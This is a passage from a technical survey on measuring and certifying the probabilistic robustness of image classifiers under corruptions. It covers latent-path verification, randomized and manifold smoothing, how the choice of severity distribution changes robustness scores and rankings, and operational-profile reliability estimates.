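With a good generator, the images along this path show the head turning. PR over the path is the share of α values for which the classifier is correct.

Most layers of these networks either multiply by a matrix, which turns a straight line into another straight line, or apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU can bend the line. For example, if a number inside the network rises steadily from −1 to 3 along the path, ReLU's output is zero for the first quarter of the path and then rises. The program splits the line at the bend and gives the two pieces weights of 0.25 and 0.75. After the last layer, the exact PR is the total weight of the parts on the correct side of the decision boundary.

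The number of pieces can become too large for the computer's memory. GenProve therefore replaces groups of short neighboring pieces with boxes that enclose them. A box keeps the total weight of its pieces but not their exact positions, so the result becomes a pair of limits:

- lower limit = weight of the exact pieces on the correct side + weight of boxes entirely on that side
- upper limit = weight of the exact pieces on the correct side + weight of boxes at least partly on that side

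Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of six pieces. One box encloses the five short pieces, which have a total weight of 0.6, and lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary. The sixth piece has a weight of 0.4 and crosses the boundary. If a quarter of its length were on the wrong side, PR would be 0.9, and using the box would lose no precision.

Earlier verification methods usually enclose all the images in one convex shape, which contains every weighted average of any two points in it. For images of a turning head, the shape includes the average of the first and last portraits, a double exposure that the generator never produces. In tests on handwritten digits and celebrity portraits, these methods could not prove any useful bound.

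For 100 pairs of portraits, an early version of GenProve bounded average consistency, the share of the path between two portraits on which a classifier kept detecting the same attributes, to an interval less than 0.002 wide. This took under 30 seconds per pair for a generator and classifier with almost 100,000 neurons combined. In another test, Mirman and colleagues added a mustache to one portrait and proved that 30 of 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along the whole path. For "no beard", the answer stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. Random sampling would need almost 600 million draws to get an interval that narrow at 95% confidence.

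The calculation can be precise even if the path doesn't represent only the intended change. For example, the latent direction for a mustache may also add some beard, in which case a changed answer would be correct. A uniform distribution over α also gives no information about how often people turn their heads to each angle.

### One latent direction for each kind of change

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) identifies three problems with using a line between two images. The second image may not exist. For example, nobody may have photographed the same dog both standing and lying down. The line may also change more than intended, such as a person's gender when only the head should turn. Finally, it may leave the intended range, for example by passing through a 90-degree rotation between an original image and its 30-degree rotation.

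Their system, GCert, instead gives each kind of change its own direction in the latent space:

x' = G(z + a·v), with 0 ≤ a ≤ a_max,

where G is the generator, z the code of the original image, v a vector of length 1 and a the severity. To find v, Yuan and colleagues compute the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent number. A small step v changes the image by about Jv, so the squared size of the change is vᵀJᵀJv. They remove what they treat as noise from JᵀJ and take the main perpendicular directions of the rest. For large celebrity portraits, this gave about 35 directions. To change only the eyes, they take a direction that affects the eye region and project it onto directions that leave the rest of the picture alone.

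They also retrain the generator so that images change gradually along each direction. An extra training term compares the image at an intermediate code with the corresponding mixture of the two end images. This term alone would favor double exposures, but the generator's usual training objective still favors realistic images.

The path is again a straight line of codes, so existing exact methods and GenProve can process it. In one test, a network decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and GCert altered one of them. The table gives bounds on the share of each path where the network's answer stayed the same, averaged over 100 pairs.

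| Change | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Head orientation | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair color | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Nose size | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Eyes opened, closed or behind glasses | 60.3% | 69.7% |

In a driving test, GCert proved that a network's steering decision stayed the same on 96.2% of 500 images in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog. The method can fail to prove a true statement, so the decision may also have stayed the same on some of the other 38.3% in heavy fog.

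Yuan and colleagues describe their guarantee as complete, meaning that the path contains every image of the intended change and nothing else. This guarantee depends on the directions being independent and the images changing continuously, and the evidence for both is limited. They checked rotations, shifts and similar changes by measuring the rectangle around an object, and all the checks passed. For faces and weather, they only looked at examples. Perpendicular directions can still be entangled if, for instance, the training photographs link age with hair color. J also changes as the code moves, so a direction that affects only the eyes at the start of the path may affect more later.

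A comparison with DeepG, an earlier method for rotations, has a similar problem. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, the possible values of each pixel span 0.075 on average with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG. A narrower range makes a proof easier. But DeepG's ranges cover everything the rotation formula can produce, while GCert's cover what its generator produces. GCert's ranges could be narrower partly because the generator fails to reproduce some rotated digits.

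### Guarantees from smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier f with a new classifier h. To classify x, h adds random noise to many copies of x and returns the label that f gives most often:

h(x) = the most likely value of f(x + δ), where δ is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

Let p_A be a lower confidence limit on the probability of that label. If p_A is above one half, h gives the same label to every input within a distance

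r = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Moving the input by r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, every copy with a different label lies beyond a flat boundary straight ahead, and the share of the original label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). This share reaches one half exactly at the radius above. For example, if all of 100 noisy copies get the same label and the allowed risk of error is 0.1%, then p_A is 0.933 and r is 1.5σ.

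When the label is correct, p_A is a lower bound on the PR of f. Smoothing therefore turns a modest PR for f into adversarial robustness for h. Because f may still fail on many inputs inside the region, the guarantee is useful only to someone who deploys h. Each decision by h requires running f many times, and Pautov and colleagues designed CC-Cert partly to avoid these repeated runs.

Li and colleagues' transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) adds the noise to the parameters of a transformation. Brightening an image by b₁ and then by b₂ equals brightening it by b₁ + b₂, apart from clipping. If h averages over random brightness changes, an attacker who brightens the image only shifts the noise, and a similar argument gives a guaranteed range of brightness. Gaussian blur also works because the squared widths of successive blurs add. Rotation is harder because interpolation makes two small rotations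 slightly different from one large one. To get a guarantee for every angle within 30 degrees, Li and colleagues test many closely spaced angles, bound how much the image can change between them, and use pixel noise to cover that change.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) applies smoothing to a generator's latent code. The smoothed classifier h returns the most likely value of f(g(z + δ)), and the result is a radius in latent space. A separate method handles changes to attributes such as wing color. Each draw flips each of K attributes with probability ρ and generates an image, and the method returns the most common label across draws. With the paper's 15 bird attributes and ρ = 0.1, a draw flips 1.5 attributes on average.

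A guarantee against attribute changes requires f to give nearly all noisy versions the same label. Changing one attribute of the original makes some noisy versions nine times as likely (0.9/0.1 = 9), and in the worst case these are the versions that f classifies differently. Their total share before the change must therefore be below 0.5/9, so the main label needs more than 94.4% of the draws. For two changed attributes, the factor is 81 and the main label needs more than 99.3%.

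In the certified results, whether the ordinary classifier or the one that first predicts attributes tolerated more changes depended on the task. Using this form of h on a photograph would require first finding the photograph's code, and the guarantee would not cover any reconstruction error.

### An ellipsoid from nearest neighbors

Randomized Manifold Smoothing, which Niazi and colleagues published in November 2026, takes the shape of its noise from the 500 training images nearest to x. Let x₁, …, x_k be these images and μ their average. Their covariance matrix is

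Σ = (1/(k − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ = UΛUᵀ,

where U again contains the neighbors' main directions of variation and Λ the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along them. The noise has covariance σ²Σ.

The usual guarantee requires equal noise in all directions. Niazi and colleagues get this by changing coordinates. They write each nearby image as x' = x + UΛ^½ v, so that the noise in v has the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The ordinary argument then guarantees a ball ‖v‖ ≤ r, with r = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). In pixel space, that ball becomes

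{x + UΛ^½ v : ‖v‖ ≤ r},

an ellipsoid that extends r√λⱼ along direction j. With r = 0.75, it reaches 7.5 in a direction where the neighbors have a standard deviation of 10, and 0.075 where they have a standard deviation of 0.1.

The ellipsoid is long in some directions but has no thickness in most, because each portrait has 150,528 color values and 500 neighbors supply at most 500 directions. An arbitrary change to a single pixel, however small, almost always lies outside the region.

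The guarantee also assumes that the noise keeps the shape it has at x. For a different image x' inside the ellipsoid, the guarantee holds only if h still uses the neighbors of x. A deployed system would not know x and would naturally look up the neighbors of x' instead. Niazi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that noise that adapts to each input can break the guarantee unless it changes slowly. They prove that if the images lie on a smooth surface, the estimated ellipsoid approaches an ideal one as the data become denser. This proof does not address the change of neighbors between x and x'.

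### What accounts for 92% against 45%

In the smile test at σ = 0.5, manifold smoothing scored 92% and ordinary smoothing 45%. An image counts as certified in this test if h classifies it correctly with any positive radius. Niazi and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image, and f has to classify only 66 of them correctly for the image to be certified. Because f may fail on up to about a third of a certified image's noisy copies, the 92% is not a PR score.

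At σ = 0.5, the typical ℓ2 length of the noise is 194 for ordinary smoothing and 30 for manifold smoothing. Niazi and colleagues ran a further comparison in their appendix to separate the effects of size and shape. Their method scored 91% in that comparison at σ = 0.5.

| Noise | Certified at σ = 0.5 | Certified at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 45% |
| Ordinary, reduced to the length of manifold noise | 80% | 47% |
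| Same length, equal strength in the neighbors' directions only | 89% | 82% |
| Manifold | 91% | 86% |

At σ = 0.5, reducing the noise accounts for 35 of the 46 points between the top and bottom rows. At σ = 1, it accounts for only 2 of 41, while restricting the noise to directions in which the neighbors differ accounts for 35. The choice of directions therefore matters much more at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.5, the setting with the most striking headline result. Scaling each direction by its variance adds only two to four points, or two to four of the 100 test portraits.

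With 92 successes in 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%. That range is still far from 45%, and the gap remained when Niazi and colleagues used up to 1,000 images.

The 45% mostly reflects the share of unsmiling people in the test, because under heavy ordinary noise the classifier predicts "no smile" for almost every image. The classifier was trained on clean portraits, and Niazi and colleagues added noise only when testing. Ordinary smoothing usually relies on training with noisy images, which would probably have raised the baseline.

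### Variation that the model leaves out

All of these guarantees apply only within the neighborhood that the tester has modeled. If a proof covers every image in a region, but 5% of the variants that a camera records lie outside it, the real failure rate could be as high as 5% even though the proof is correct. Drawing more samples can reduce the risk of a wrong certificate to almost any level, but it does not extend the guarantee to variants outside the region.

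Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for generators. If a generator has only seen faces with closed eyes, GCert cannot certify a face recognition network against opening them. They suggest training the generator further on the missing kind of image and report that a few dozen examples are often enough, but the tester has to know which kind is missing.

Manifold smoothing depends on the training images in the same way. It works best on collections such as celebrity portraits, where the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place. Niazi and colleagues note that applying it to ordinary photographs would need further research, because objects can appear anywhere in the frame. If no nearby training image shows the same object slightly to the left, an image shifted a few pixels in that direction can fall outside the ellipsoid.

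## How much does the sampling distribution change the robustness score?

Two testers who use the same photographs, corruption and range of severities can still report different robustness scores for the same classifier if one samples mild variants more often. The difference depends on how much accuracy falls as severity rises and how much the two sampling distributions differ.

Let s be the severity, a(s) the classifier's accuracy at that severity, and p(s) the probability density from which the tester draws s. Averaged over the test images, PR is

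PR = ∫ a(s) p(s) ds.

The accuracy-severity curve a(s) depends on the classifier and the test images, while the tester chooses p(s). For a test with a few fixed levels, such as ImageNet-C, the integral becomes a weighted sum over the levels.

### A limit on the difference

If a second tester uses the density q(s), the two scores differ by

PR_p − PR_q = ∫ a(s) [p(s) − q(s)] ds.

Both densities have a total probability of 1, so p must exceed q at some severities by as much as it falls short at others. The share of probability that has to move to turn q into p is the *total variation distance*,

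TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p(s) − q(s)| ds.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The difference in scores equals this share, multiplied by the change in average accuracy between the severities that the probability leaves and those where it arrives. Neither average can lie outside the range of a(s), so

|PR_p − PR_q| ≤ (max a − min a) × TV(p, q).

For example, if accuracy stays between 85% and 95% and the distance is 0.3, the scores differ by at most three points.

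This limit is sometimes far too high, because the total variation distance ignores how far the probability moves. For example, the distance between five fixed severities (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and a uniform draw from 0 to 1 is 1, the maximum, because a continuous draw practically never lands exactly on one of the five points. But turning one distribution into the other moves the probability by only 0.05 on average. For a smooth accuracy curve, this average move multiplied by the curve's steepest slope is also a valid limit. If accuracy never changes faster than 0.6 per unit of severity, the two scores differ by at most 0.03.

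### Two classifiers that change places

Suppose severity s runs from 0 to 1. Classifier A has accuracy 1 − 0.6s, so it is perfect on unchanged images and right 40% of the time at full severity. Classifier B has accuracy 0.75 at every severity.

| Density of severity | Average severity | PR of A | PR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, p(s) = 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Mostly mild, q(s) = 2(1 − s) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

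B wins under the first density and A under the second. The second density is higher than the first for severities below 0.5, and the area between them there is

∫₀^0.5 [2(1 − s) − 1] ds = 0.25.

The total variation distance is therefore 0.25, so A's score can change by at most 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. It actually changes by 0.10, because a quarter of the probability moves from an average severity of 5/6, where A's accuracy is 0.5, to an average of 1/6, where it is 0.9.

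The two lines cross at a severity of about 0.42. Because both are straight, A scores better whenever the average severity is below that point, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. For curved lines, the tester needs the full density of severities.

The same limit applies to one classifier's lead over another, with a(s) replaced by the difference between their curves. That difference ranges from 0.25 in A's favor to 0.35 in B's, so moving a quarter of the probability can change the lead by up to 0.15. B's lead of 0.05 under uniform sampling is therefore too small to rule out a reversal. If B's accuracy were 0.90 throughout, it would lead by 0.20, and no distribution within 0.25 of uniform could reverse the ranking.

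A tester who records the severity of every draw can calculate the score for a different distribution without running the network again. The tester weights each result by q(s)/p(s), as in importance sampling, where p is the density used in the test and q is the new one. Going from the uniform density to the mostly mild one loses little precision, since 1,000 reweighted draws are about as precise as 750 draws taken directly from the mostly mild density. But reweighting can't supply results for severities missing from the first test.

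### Uniform in which variable?

As with blur width, sampling noise strength uniformly in one variable makes it uneven in another, and this can reverse a robustness ranking. Suppose two testers add Gaussian noise to images, with standard deviations from 0 to 1 in some unit. One draws the standard deviation uniformly. The other draws the variance uniformly and takes its square root. For the second tester, the standard deviation is at most s when the variance is at most s², which has probability s². The density of the standard deviation is therefore 2s, so strong noise is more common than weak noise.

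Both testers could accurately report that they sampled the noise level uniformly. But if classifier A's accuracy falls with the standard deviation as before, the first tester gives it 0.70 and the second 0.60. A third classifier that scores 0.65 at every noise level therefore scores below A in the first test and above it in the second.

The effect can be much larger when one variable is inversely proportional to another. The fog density β is about 3 divided by the visibility in meters, so it falls from 0.06 to 0.003 as visibility rises from 50 to 1,000 meters. If a tester draws visibility uniformly from this range, 5% of the images have a visibility below 100 meters, compared with 53% if the tester draws β uniformly. Either choice makes a strong assumption about how often each level of visibility occurs.

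### Half-normal and uniform severities in RobustCLEVR

In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) tested how much the severity distribution matters. They used computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes and six "object-centric" models, which are networks that learn to divide a picture into separate objects without labeled examples. The score is the average overlap between the objects a model finds and the true ones, where 100 is a perfect match. The integral and its limit still apply because this score, though not a probability, is an average over severities.

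For each corruption, they rendered 10,000 scenes with uniform severities and 10,000 with half-normal ones. A half-normal variable is the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero, so smaller values are more likely. The motion-blur score for a model called IODINE fell from 46.1 under uniform severities to 30.8 under half-normal ones. This seems odd, because favoring mild blur should raise the score.

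The two settings cover different ranges. The table gives the distributions and IODINE's scores for five corruptions. IODINE scores about 66 on unchanged scenes.

| Corruption | Uniform range | Half-normal scale | Half-normal draws above the uniform range | Score, uniform | Score, half-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 | 62% | 46.1 | 30.8 |
| Clouds | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 32% | 39.5 | 32.8 |
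| White noise | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 32% | 67.1 | 65.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 1 to 11 | 11 | 32% | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| Defocus | 1 to 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 64.2 | 66.6 |

For motion blur, 62% of the half-normal draws are stronger than anything in the uniform test. The other 38% lie between 0 and 0.1, where the half-normal density is nearly flat, so they should score about 46, as the uniform draws did. The stronger draws must then average about 21 for the overall score to be 30.8. Almost all of the drop therefore comes from extending the severity range rather than from reweighting severities within the original range. Drenkow and Unberath attribute the drop to the half-normal distribution's long tail, but the stronger draws are too large a share of the distribution to be called a tail.

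Defocus comes closest to a pure change of weights, because almost no half-normal draws exceed the uniform range, although about a quarter fall below it. As expected, the half-normal score for defocus is higher than the uniform score, by 2.4 points for IODINE and by about 4 for two other models, GNM and SPACE.

Rankings changed less than scores. The paper gives results for seven corruptions, and on each, the same model came first under both distributions. The order of the six models changed for clouds, lens distortion and gamma (a brightness change that raises each pixel value to a power), but each time only two adjacent models swapped places. The order stayed the same for motion blur, where the scores changed most.

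### Corruptions that occur together

With several corruptions, the tester also chooses how often they occur together. Suppose low light and motion blur each affect 20% of a camera's images. A classifier is right on 95% of images with neither, 85% of images with only one and 40% of images with both. If the two are independent, 4% of images have both, 32% have only one, and the overall score is 89.6%. If the two always occur together, 20% of images have both, and the score falls to 84% even though each corruption is as common as before.

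Drenkow and Unberath built this kind of dependence into a second set of tests. They arranged the corruptions in a chain, in which the strength of each can depend on the previous one, and each step alters the image that the last step produced. They ran the chain once with uniform and once with non-uniform severities. IODINE's scores after the first five steps were:

| After this step | Uniform | Non-uniform |
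|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| Gamma | 39.4 | 49.9 |
| Lens distortion | 36.6 | 46.5 |
| Motion blur | 32.6 | 41.3 |

In the chain, the motion-blur score is higher with non-uniform severities, the opposite of the result for motion blur alone. But the chain's score is measured on images that have also been through four other corruptions, and the nine-point gap was already there after the gamma step, so the gap is little evidence about motion blur itself.

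The chain also changed which model ranked first. On motion blur alone, a model called SPAIR led under both distributions, with GNM third. After the motion-blur step of the chain, GNM led under both. After the gamma step, GNM led with uniform severities (53.3 to SPAIR's 46.8), but SPAIR led with non-uniform ones (58.7 to GNM's 55.5). The order changed mainly because SPAIR scored 11.9 points higher with non-uniform severities, while GNM scored only 2.2 points higher.

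These results show that dependence can change a ranking, but not which ranking would hold for a real camera. In the equations the paper lists, heavy clouds reduce the Gaussian blur to its minimum, and the strength of the motion blur doesn't actually depend on the step before it. Drenkow and Unberath chose the links to produce visually complex images and don't claim that the links match real causes.

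### Equal weight on visible change

One way to avoid an arbitrary parameter is to measure severity by its effect on the picture. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, use Hu and colleagues' measure of visual change, v = 1 − VIF, which is 0 for an intact image and 1 when no visual information is left. Their score is

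R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv,

the area under the accuracy curve, with equal weight on every amount of visual change.

To estimate it, they draw the corruption's parameter uniformly, apply the corruption and measure v for each image. They sort the images into 40 bins by v, calculate the accuracy in each bin and fit a smooth curve that can only fall. The curve starts at the accuracy on unchanged images, which helps where a bin has too few images. They apply the weights after fitting the curve, so the number of images in a bin affects only how precise that part of the curve is, not how much the bin counts.

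They used this measure to check which amounts of visual change ImageNet-C contains, counting a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. For the nine corruptions they compared, ImageNet-C covered between 33% of the range (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness). Their own test sets covered between 59% and 100%, with a fifth as many images. Coverage in their sets was lowest for shot noise and impulse noise. The amount of noise grows exponentially with the parameter, so uniform draws of the parameter rarely give a small visual change.

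For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, and this affects the ranking. SIN, a network trained on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks, is more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise than SIN_IN_IN, which also trained on ordinary photographs, but SIN_IN_IN scores higher when Shen and colleagues weight the whole range equally. A plausible reason is that training on ordinary photographs helps most when the image is still fairly clear. Two versions of another network, NoisyMix, score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but one scores higher over the full range.

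Under uniform noise, the larger of two DeiT vision transformers is more accurate up to a visual change of about 0.8. Beyond that point, its accuracy quickly drops well below that of the smaller one. If all levels of visual change are weighted equally, only a fifth of the score comes from changes above 0.8, where the smaller network is better. A tester who expects mostly very noisy images would choose the smaller network.

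To compare networks with people, Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and sorted it into one of 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers for corrupted images, across 14 types of corruption. Their accuracy declined slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point, at about 0.8 for uniform noise. The human curve makes the scale more meaningful than a raw parameter because it shows how much damage begins to matter to people.

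It doesn't show how often that damage occurs, though. There is no physical reason why cameras or weather would produce visual changes between 0.9 and 1 as often as changes between 0 and 0.1. Shen and colleagues suggest in a footnote giving heavy snow more weight for networks used in the Arctic, but their published scores all use equal weights.

Equal weighting up to 1 also includes images that nobody can recognize, and their share depends on the corruption. If Hu and colleagues' limits of 0.48 for color jitter and 0.91 for Gaussian noise also held for the new task, 52% of a network's color-jitter score would come from images that people find harder than the originals, compared with 9% for Gaussian noise. A second score partly corrects for this by measuring how much of the area under the human curve the network also covers.

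The robustness score still depends on the choice of variable when images are sampled uniformly over VIF. VIF is one of several measures of image quality, and a uniform distribution over another one would weight the same images differently. VIF also works only for changes to pixel values, so it can't put rotations or shifts on the same scale.

The way the tester draws the parameter can still affect the curve itself. If bright photographs have a visual change near 0.5 over a narrow range of brightness settings and dark ones over a wide range, uniform draws will put more dark photographs in the bin around 0.5, and the accuracy in that bin will mostly be accuracy on dark photographs. Drawing the visual change v first, and then finding the setting that produces it for each photograph, would avoid this but would require more computation.

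### Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise in PRBench

The participants did about equally well with Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise when the visual change was the same. The networks also handled Gaussian and uniform noise similarly up to a visual change of 0.8, but above that they did better with uniform noise. PRBench, by Zhang and colleagues, provides some evidence on whether the shape of the noise distribution affects the ranking of training methods.

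They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in five ways and tested each version with 100 random perturbations per image. Three versions trained on images with random noise. A fourth used adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the network's loss to search for a damaging perturbation. The table gives PR at a radius of 0.12, the largest they tested.

| Training | Uniform test noise | Gaussian test noise | Laplace test noise |
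|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 30.6% | 29.8% |
| With uniform noise | 70.5% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| With Laplace noise | 84.4% | 66.4% | 65.2% |
| With Gaussian noise | 85.3% | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 94.9% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

The training methods rank in the same order in every column, although the scores differ a great deal. The score for ordinary training drops 16 points from uniform to Gaussian noise, while the score for adversarial training drops 3. Training on one kind of noise also doesn't give a network an advantage on that kind. The network trained with Laplace noise ranks third even when tested on Laplace noise.

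The columns seem to differ mainly because the noise has a different strength at the same nominal radius. Gaussian noise at a radius of 0.08 gives almost the same scores as uniform noise at 0.10: 61.9% and 61.7% for ordinary training, 82.5% and 82.3% for training with uniform noise, and 96.7% and 96.6% for adversarial training. A small vision transformer shows the same pattern, with 89.9% and 89.7%. These radii differ by a factor of 1.25, which is about what one would expect if the radius sets the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and the software clips each value at the radius. The clipped noise would then have a standard deviation of 0.72 times the radius, compared with 0.58 for uniform noise, making it 1.24 times as strong.

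The shape of the noise distribution probably matters so little because the inputs have so many dimensions. The component of the noise in a given direction is usually a sum of thousands of small independent contributions, which is close to normally distributed whether the contributions are uniform, Gaussian or Laplace. Only the standard deviation of that sum then affects how often the noise crosses a nearly flat decision boundary. Swapping one kind of independent pixel noise for another is therefore a weak test of whether a ranking depends on the distribution, and changing from Gaussian blur to fog, or from mild to severe noise, is a stronger one.

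The way Zhang and colleagues count images also makes the ranking look more stable than it is. They average PR only over images that the network classifies correctly before any noise, and adversarial training lowers that share from 94.9% to 83.8%. Multiplying PR by accuracy on clean images gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both before and after the noise:

| Training | Uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
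|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

By this count, adversarial training is nine points behind ordinary training at the smallest radius and 35 points ahead at the largest. Training with Gaussian noise is ahead of adversarial training at the two smaller radii and level with it at 0.12. But when the test noise is Gaussian, adversarial training scores 76.7% at radius 0.12 and training with Gaussian noise scores 65.8%. So when mistakes on clean images count, the best training method depends on how often strong noise occurs.

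### When the choice matters little

When a classifier's PR changes little with radius, the sampling distribution has almost no effect on its own score. In PRBench's original count, PR after adversarial training falls only from 99.6% at a radius of 0.03 to 94.9% at 0.12. If PR stays between those values at the radii in between, moving a quarter of the sampling probability within that range changes the average by at most 1.2 points. For ordinary training, where PR falls from 97.6% to 47.1%, the same shift changes the average by at most 12.6 points.

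If one classifier is better at every severity, it scores better under every distribution over those severities, though the size of its lead may change. Drenkow and Unberath found a large gap of this kind when they retrained IODINE with a few corrupted scenes among the clean ones. On Gaussian blur, retraining lowered its score from 64.5 to 28.3 with uniform severities and from 62.7 to 27.4 with half-normal ones, so the two versions rank in the same order under both distributions.

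A tester can check for crossings by plotting both curves, preferably with confidence intervals, since curves that run close together may cross by chance. The check has to cover every severity that could occur in use, because a model that leads over part of the range may not lead over the rest. For some corruptions, ImageNet-C leaves out most of the range of visual change. Crossings are common enough to look for. On the painting-style images in CNS-Bench, for example, one transformer does better than its rivals at low severity but worse at high severity.

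Where two curves cross, the choice between the classifiers depends on how much probability lies on each side of the crossing. In the example with classifiers A and B, a tester only needs to know whether the average severity is above or below 0.42, which is much easier to determine than the full density. If that is uncertain, the tester can compare the classifiers under several plausible distributions, including the least favorable one for each.

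## What can be measured when the deployment distribution is unknown?

A tester rarely knows exactly how often each kind of fog, blur or tilt will affect a camera's images, but usually knows something about it. With enough recordings from the field, the tester can estimate the distribution and report a single PR. With only rough guesses about the conditions, the tester can report a PR for each guess. If the tester knows only limits on what could happen, they can look for the lowest PR that any distribution within those limits gives. The distributions the tester considers possible form the *admissible set*.

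### Estimating the distribution from field data

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs that a program meets in use its *operational profile*. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes testing with such profiles as established practice for conventional software, supported by industry standards. For a classifier, the probability of getting the next input wrong is

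λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where Op(x) is the density of the profile, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate λ by dividing the input space into small cells and summing Opᵢ × λᵢ, the probability of each cell times the failure rate inside it. They estimate the cell probabilities with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every recorded input and adds up the bumps. This requires only unlabeled recordings, but estimating the failure rates requires labels. The cells are small enough that the label of a recorded input should hold throughout its cell. An empty cell gets the label that the classifier itself predicts most often there, so an empty cell where the classifier is consistently wrong would count as correct.

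Image space has too many dimensions to cover with cells, so for MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues built the cells in a VAE's latent space, with 8 and 16 dimensions respectively, and tested norm balls around images from the most likely cells. On MNIST, the average failure rate of the tested cells was 10.7%, and weighting them by the profile lowered it to 3.7%. On CIFAR-10, the weighting made almost no difference (23.8% and 23.4%). Both calculations use the existing dataset as if it were field data. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers usually collect training images in balanced numbers per class, but classes are seldom balanced in real use.

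An operational profile also supplies only part of the information needed to measure PR. It estimates how common each kind of image is, but the method assumes uniform noise inside each cell. Zhao and colleagues list the true distribution of small natural variations as an open problem.

Estimating a distribution over severity is much easier than estimating one over whole images. Suppose a tester already knows the accuracy-severity curve a(s), takes n independent readings of the severity at the site, and averages a(s) over them. The standard error of the resulting PR is at most

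(max a − min a) / (2√n).

Classifier A from the previous section is right on every image at zero severity and on 40% at full severity. For A, 100 severity readings give an estimate of average accuracy with a standard error of at most three percentage points. The readings need no labels, but they must be independent: a hundred taken on the same foggy morning provide little more information than a single reading.

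Distribution-aware testing also uses estimated profiles, in this case to find failures worth fixing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that tests that ignore the profile waste effort on failures that hardly ever occur in use. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) estimate from the training data how common each test image's features are. They multiply this estimate by a measure of fragility, such as how steeply the network's loss rises near the image, and keep the images with the highest products. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the most promising candidates, then searches a norm ball around each of these images for others that look like the original but that the network gets wrong.

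The share of errors that such a search finds does not estimate PR, and neither does the error rate on ImageNet-D's deliberately difficult images. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* also distinguishes finding as many failures as possible from assessing reliability.

### Reweighting one test for several distributions

Without field data, a tester can still score a classifier under several plausible distributions by reweighting a single test, as in the previous section. If the test used the density p and the tester wants the score for q, each result gets the weight w = q(s)/p(s), and the new score is

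Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Unequal weights cost some precision. The usual measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ n (E[w])² / E[w²].

When uniform severities are reweighted to the mostly mild density q(s) = 2(1 − s), the weights have E[w] = 1 and E[w²] = ∫₀¹ 4(1 − s)² ds = 4/3, so 10,000 uniform draws give about as precise an estimate as 7,500 draws taken directly from q. This holds for a classifier with the same accuracy at every severity. For classifier A, the equivalent number is about 9,200, because the draws with large weights are mild images, which A nearly always classifies correctly.

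The effective sample size falls quickly as the new distribution becomes more concentrated. With q(s) = 10(1 − s)⁹, which has an average severity of 0.09, E[w²] is 5.3 and the effective sample size falls to 1,900. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, warn that reweighted estimates have high variance when the ratio of the two densities is large. For small changes in distribution, they instead use a second-order approximation to estimate the change in a model's loss.

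Reweighting can't account for severities that the first test never sampled, because there are no results to weight. In Drenkow and Unberath's motion-blur tests, it would have predicted a score of about 46 for IODINE under the half-normal distribution, but the measured score was 30.8. If a share m of the new distribution lies outside the tested range, and the classifier's reweighted score inside the range is R, its PR lies between (1 − m)R and (1 − m)R + m. For example, if m is 5% and R is 90%, the PR is between 85.5% and 90.5%.

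The PRs measured on a few distributions also bound the PR on any mixture of them, because a mixture's PR is the weighted average of the separate PRs. If a classifier's PR is 92% under summer conditions and 81% under winter conditions, its PR on any mixture of the two is at least 81%.

### Finding the worst distribution on a severity scale

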